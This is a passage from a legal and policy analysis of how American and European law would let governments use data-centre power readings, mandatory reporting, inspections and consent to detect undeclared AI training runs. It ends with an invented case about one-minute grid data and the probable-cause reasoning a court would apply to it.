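The law is less settled for the computing hall, because the Supreme Court has not decided whether a heat scan of a non-residential building is a search. A company would have its best argument that measurements were a search if they ran for weeks and showed when it trained its models. Clamping a sensor onto a data centre's own cable without permission is riskier still, because under *Jones*, physically intruding on property to gather information is a search. Attaching the sensor would probably count as one, however little it recorded.

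In Europe, a photograph of outdoor equipment is unlikely to breach Article 8. A long recording of activity inside a company's building could interfere with the company's Article 8 rights, as recognised in *Société Colas Est*, so the authority would need a clear legal basis and a proportionate reason. The Strasbourg court has not said exactly when heat or power measurements of business premises interfere with those rights.

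### Asking the utility or grid operator

An agency can ask a utility or grid operator for readings it already holds, without going near the site. The closest American ruling is *Golden Valley*, in which the Ninth Circuit required only that home electricity records sought by administrative subpoena be relevant to the investigation. A data centre's owner would have an even weaker constitutional objection, because the centre's readings reveal nothing about family life and under *Morton Salt* companies have weaker privacy rights than individuals.

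A data centre's owner could cite *Chatrie* to argue that a business has no real choice about using electricity. But the Court in that case was concerned with people's movements. A company that connects a 50 MW site also negotiates a detailed contract, chooses its location and can sometimes generate its own power. It knows the grid operator will watch a load of that size closely.

That contract might help the owner more than the constitution would. *Golden Valley* left open whether a company's promise of confidentiality to its customers could justify resisting a subpoena. State law may also help, since the California statute in the Sacramento case protects a "customer's" consumption data, and a data centre served by a public utility in California could try to invoke it. The utility could also insist on a chance to object before facing a penalty, as the hotels did in *Patel*.

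These records would understate the power use of some data centres, because a meter on the connection to the public grid does not measure electricity that a site generates with its own turbines and uses itself. An agency that saw a low or irregular grid reading from such a data centre could badly misjudge the site's computing.

The European decisions on home meters are of little help to a data centre operator, because the GDPR does not normally cover company data. *État luxembourgeois v B* (2020) is a closer ruling. The Luxembourg tax authority had ordered a company and a bank to provide information about a taxpayer. The Court of Justice held that whoever receives such an order must be able to challenge it in court, but that the taxpayer under investigation does not need an immediate right to do so if other remedies are available later. By analogy, a grid operator could contest a demand for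 a data centre's power data, while the data centre might have to wait until the authority used the data against it.

An American agency with clear statutory authority would very probably get the readings. The result is less certain in the EU, because it depends on whether a law authorises the request and whether the authority needs so much detail.

### Requiring companies to report

Governments can also ask operators directly. EU Delegated Regulation 2024/1364 requires data centres with at least 500 kW of installed computing demand to report annually on matters such as energy and water use, waste heat, and server and storage capacity. The rules distinguish between a company's own data centre and one that it shares with tenants, but do not require operators to report whether the computers train AI models. The European Commission and national governments must keep individual sites' reports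 confidential and publish combined figures.

Texas Senate Bill 6, which took effect in June 2025, mainly covers how very large users, generally those of 75 MW or more, connect to the grid. A company must tell the utility whether it has made a similar connection request elsewhere in the state and give information about its backup generators. During a severe shortage, the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, can order newly connected sites to cut their demand. These provisions don't require a company to explain what its computers do.

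The national grid rules now being written come closer to workload reporting. On 16 July 2026, the federal energy regulator, FERC, ordered the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) to propose mandatory standards for large computing sites by the end of the year (*Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration*). NERC writes grid reliability standards, which become enforceable in the United States once FERC approves them.

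Meier (2026), in *NERC Computational Load Update*, described the August drafts for ERCOT. They would cover sites of at least 50 MW connected at 100 kilovolts or more. Planners would have to collect, among other things, the "expected use(s) or behavior(s)" of each site's computing equipment, with updates at least every 13 months. The definition of a computing site lists AI training and cryptocurrency mining as separate activities. An operator might therefore have to declare training in advance, although planners would decide how much detail to demand.

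The rules are meant to keep the grid stable. Meier notes that on 22 July 2026, data centres in the area served by Dominion, a Virginia utility, cut their demand by about 3.8 gigawatts after a network fault. Sudden drops of that size can destabilise the grid, so the drafts also require recorders at each site's main transformers. NERC's existing standard for similar recorders on the transmission grid requires at least 30 readings a second, while the detection method of Kimpson and colleagues needs about two. If the new recorders work at a similar rate, equipment installed to study grid faults could also supply data detailed enough to look for training.

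| Rule | Smallest site covered | Must the operator describe the computing? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Regulation 2024/1364 | 500 kW of installed computing demand | No |
| Texas Senate Bill 6 | Generally 75 MW | No |
| NERC drafts, August 2026 | 50 MW, connected at 100 kV or more | Yes, its expected use or behaviour |

In October, the standards still needed approval from NERC's board and federal regulators (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). NERC sent its proposal to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). It had also prepared an alert of its most serious kind, with recommended or essential actions on modelling and monitoring large computing sites (NERC, 2026).

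*Morton Salt* is the closest American ruling on such duties, and it strongly favours the government. The miners' survey shows that an agency must still follow proper procedure and stay within its statutory powers. FERC's authority here concerns reliability, which could justify asking how a site's load will behave during a fault, and probably whether the site trains AI, since training can make demand swing sharply. Reliability would be a weak basis for collecting data to enforce limits on AI.

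The EU can ask companies about training more directly. Under the AI Act, a company that uses more than a set amount of computing to train a general-purpose model must notify the European Commission. Its technical documentation must also cover the computing used for training and the model's known or estimated energy consumption. A regulator with that information would need power meter data mainly to check whether the company is telling the truth.

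European companies also have some protection against self-incrimination that American ones lack. In *Orkem v Commission* (1989), the Court of Justice held that competition investigators could demand facts and documents but could not force a company to admit that it had broken the law. That rule would probably allow a duty to report power use, but it might not allow a question such as "when did you exceed the training limit?"

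### Meters and inspections required by law

The more accurate methods require physical access. Gargiulo and Kulp think a regulator using their probe would probably need to monitor the site continuously. Kimpson's method needs a recording of permitted work to compare against, and an operator could corrupt that recording by secretly training a model while it is made. In one test, adding 18 five-second samples of training to the 340 samples used to set the alarm threshold completely hid one form of training. A regulator would therefore have to supervise the recording as well as protect the sensor.

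The closest American ruling on permanent metering is *Naperville*, which treated the collection of smart meter data as a reasonable search. It would only partly support a law requiring permanent meters in data centres, because a meter installed to catch companies breaking AI rules has a different purpose from one that helps a city run its grid. However, the privacy interest is weaker in a business than in a home.

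For inspections, the better comparison is *Marshall v. Barlow's*, which lets an agency get a warrant by showing it chose a business under neutral criteria. Selecting every site above 50 MW could meet that test. Congress could try to allow inspections without a warrant, as states can for vehicle junkyards, but data centres are not among the four industries the Supreme Court has recognised as closely regulated. Supporters of such a law would have to persuade the courts that advanced AI poses a danger comparable to firearms or mining, and that the industry already has enough specific regulation.

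A law that provides for warrants avoids that argument. Congress passed one in 1998 for a similar problem, when it had to let international inspectors into private American chemical plants. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act, the government must first ask for the owner's consent, which the owner can refuse for any reason. The next step depends on the type of inspection:

- For a routine inspection, the government needs an administrative warrant. It has to explain to a judge why the plant is subject to inspection, without showing that it suspects a violation.
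- For a challenge inspection, which another country requests because it suspects a violation, the government needs a criminal search warrant based on probable cause.

The Act also bars staff of the federal environmental and workplace safety agencies from accompanying the inspectors, though an FBI agent does. This makes it harder to turn a treaty inspection into a general search for other offences. AI legislation could use the same structure, with routine checks at all large sites and a requirement of probable cause for any search based on suspicion.

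The precedent is limited because it is a statute that courts have rarely tested, and because a power sensor stays in place, whereas a chemical inspection ends when the inspectors leave. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court held that California had taken farmers' property by giving union organisers a right to enter their land. It added that governments can usually require reasonable inspections as a condition of a permit. A meter required as a condition of a licence would therefore be easier to defend in court than one that officials attached to an existing site with no licensing scheme.

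European law would also allow a well-designed scheme, but *Société Colas Est* requires real safeguards, and the regulator would have to show that it needed the detail it collected. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded 10 million readings a second, but detection barely changed when they kept only one in 256. Researchers they cite have used physical measurements to recover a model's design and internal values, which can be valuable trade secrets. A regulator that kept the full recording would struggle to justify it when far fewer readings served the same purpose.

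In both places, a legislature could probably require inspections of large data centres under a statute with these protections. Continuous monitoring is more doubtful, because no court has approved using it to classify a company's computing.

### Getting the operator's consent

Consent removes most of these difficulties if it is voluntary and officials stay within its terms. A voluntary agreement on AI or electricity covers power data only if its terms include it. A company that promises to test its models for safety, or to reduce its power use in an emergency, has not agreed to let a government record its load and look for signs of training. An agreement to provide monthly totals would not cover readings taken every second.

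A new data centre needs a grid connection to buy grid power, so the connection agreement is an opportunity to ask for detailed monitoring. In June 2026 federal regulators told regional grid operators to revise their rules for data centres (Sorg and Paullin, 2026, *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules*). The operators' November proposals covered faster studies, flexible power use, new generating capacity and clearer costs (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). A future agreement could add a monitoring clause, but the company might then argue that it had no realistic alternative to accepting it, much as Spain's data protection agency argued about gas customers whose supplier needs their readings to prepare a bill.

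Who gives permission also matters. In *Chapman v. United States* (1961), the Supreme Court held that a landlord could not consent to a police search of a tenant's house. Many data centres rent space to several companies. By similar reasoning, the owner could let an agency measure the building's main supply but probably could not let it put probes on a tenant's servers.

European law leads to much the same result for company data, since the operator can agree to share its own business information. It usually cannot consent on behalf of employees or customers. Employers also cannot safely rely on employees' own consent, because they may feel unable to refuse.

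### Customers, employees and people computing at home

An operator's rights mainly concern business secrets and official access to its property. A cloud customer, who rents computing from the operator, has different interests. The total power draw of a 50 MW site normally combines many customers' work, so it reveals little about any one of them, but a probe on chips rented by a single customer could reveal when that customer trains a model.

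American courts might treat the customer as having shared the activity with the cloud company. *Chatrie* and Justice Gorsuch's property theory offer a counterargument for the customer's stored files, but they apply less well to measurements of the operator's own equipment. The customer would have a much stronger claim if a sensor could recover what users typed. Gargiulo and Kulp mention research that reconstructed text by observing which parts of an AI model were active. None of the power detectors described here does that. A device that did would resemble the microphone in *Katz*, because it would capture the content of private communications.

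In the EU, the GDPR would protect a cloud customer who is an identifiable person, such as a freelance researcher who rents a few chips. But a power reading for a whole computing hall, like one for a large factory, rarely reveals anything about an individual customer or employee.

People who run AI models at home keep the full protection that courts give to homes. Training a model day and night on eight chips that each draw 700 watts would use 5.6 kW, or about 4,030 kWh in 30 days, well above the 2,800 kWh that put a home on the first list in Sacramento. An investigator would have to distinguish this use from electric heating or cannabis lamps, and detailed readings would also reveal when the household slept. The decisions that make it easier to monitor a data centre therefore should not apply to a spare bedroom with the same equipment.

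A high size threshold would exclude homes, but rules on AI may extend beyond the largest sites. Scher and Thiergart think it may be difficult to exempt data centres with only hundreds or low thousands of chips, because operators can split training across locations. Sites of that size are still much larger than a home installation, though some belong to universities and small firms.

### An invented case: one-minute data from every large site

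Suppose a new US law requires companies to declare large training runs, and a federal agency enforces it. The agency asks a regional grid operator for one-minute power readings from every site above 50 MW over 30 days. The 200 such sites have 43,200 readings each, or 8.64 million in total. Software flags sites where the power pattern resembles training but no training has been declared, and the agency asks a judge for warrants to search them.

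At the first step, the agency needs legal authority to demand the readings. If the new law covers every site above 50 MW, the request is easier to defend than Sacramento's monthly lists, because every company whose readings are requested has a duty that the agency enforces. Relevance should be enough under *Morton Salt*. The Paperwork Reduction Act, which stopped the miners' survey, applies to requests made to ten or more people or companies, so a request to one grid operator may fall outside it. An agency that questioned the whole industry could not rely on being below that threshold.

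The screening raises a separate question about searching sites nobody suspects. Under *Kyllo*, drawing an inference from lawfully held readings is not a search in itself. A data centre operator could raise the same objection Chatrie made to the first step of the geofence warrant, but it is weaker for business sites that all have the same duty to report. A grid operator that ran the software at the agency's request could become the government's agent, but this would matter little if the agency could lawfully have run the software itself.

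A European authority would need a law that permits it both to collect power data and to use the data to infer a data centre's work. It would also have to explain why it needs one-minute readings from compliant sites, which could be difficult because such readings are poorly suited to inferring that work.

Each one-minute reading averages roughly 60 cycles of a typical training run, so the rhythm that Kimpson and colleagues looked for disappears. In their simulations, detection fell to about a third with one reading a second, and to the level of chance with one every two seconds. The software could look only for coarser signs. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) describes training as a large, fairly steady load at hourly resolution, and serving as one that varies with users' demand. Research summarised in *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) found that training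 left only about 3 percent of power capacity spare at its peaks, compared with 21 percent for serving. But cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power, and so can sites that run large batches of requests through a finished model. Batteries could make any of these loads look smoother.

The evidence the agency needs depends on the type of warrant. If the law allows routine inspections, the agency could get an administrative warrant by showing that it chose sites under a neutral plan, and would hardly need the software. For a criminal search warrant, it must show probable cause to believe that it will find evidence of a crime. Training a model is not generally a crime, so the agency would need evidence that the site had carried out a run the law required it to declare, and failing to declare it would have to be an offence.

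Power data are especially weak evidence of a run's size. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) treats estimating the amount of computing as a separate problem from identifying its type, and Kimpson and colleagues note that total energy sets only a weak limit on what a dishonest operator could have computed. A flagged site might be training several small models, none of which its operator had to declare.

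An uncertain inference can still support probable cause. The Supreme Court has declined to attach a fixed percentage to the standard, and in *Florida v. Harris* (2013) it held that a trained dog's alert can justify a search if the dog has performed reliably in controlled tests. The defendant can challenge those tests. Software that had performed well on real data centres could make a similar case, but a judge should also ask how many sites are actually breaking the law. If d is the share of offending sites that the software flags, f the share of other sites that it flags by mistake, N the number of sites and T the number of offenders, the chance that a flagged site is an offender is:

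P = dT / (dT + f(N − T))

The table applies this to the 200 sites. The first two rows assume, generously, that the agency achieves the simulated error rates for each site as a whole. The third row uses invented error rates for a less reliable one-minute screen.

| Offending sites | Offenders flagged | Other sites flagged | Chance that a flagged site is an offender |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 96% | 1% | 83% |
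| 1 | 96% | 1% | 33% |
| 10 | 80% | 20% | 17% |

The assumption about whole sites matters because thirty days contain 8,640 five-minute periods, so a 1 percent error rate for each period would produce about 86 false alarms at every innocent site. Kimpson and colleagues avoid this by combining results over time, and their method produced three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days without a large training run. An agency that quoted the 1 percent figure to a judge but flagged sites after a single alarm would seriously mislead the judge about its evidence. If it did so deliberately or recklessly, a court could throw out the warrant.

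On these facts, the one-minute screen should not be enough by itself to establish probable cause. It shows that a site draws a large, steady load, as many lawful businesses do. It could contribute to probable cause alongside other evidence, such as an employee's report or records of a chip purchase that contradicts the company's declaration. The agency could also use the screen to decide where to request faster readings.

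In *Michigan v. Tyler* (1978), which concerned a fire at a furniture store, the Supreme Court held that officials could enter under an administrative warrant to find the cause, but needed an ordinary warrant based on probable cause once they sought evidence for an arson prosecution. The agency in the invented case could therefore give prosecutors evidence that it came across during a genuine routine inspection, but it could not use an administrative warrant to avoid the criminal standard. The law that authorised collecting the data might be stricter. A promise to use the data only for statistics, like the one planned for the EIA's national survey, would rule out using them even to select sites for inspection.

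In the EU, a court could extend the limits in *Deutsche Bahn* from competition inspectors to an AI regulator. The regulator would then struggle to call a discovery accidental if its staff had arrived with a list of sites the software had flagged.
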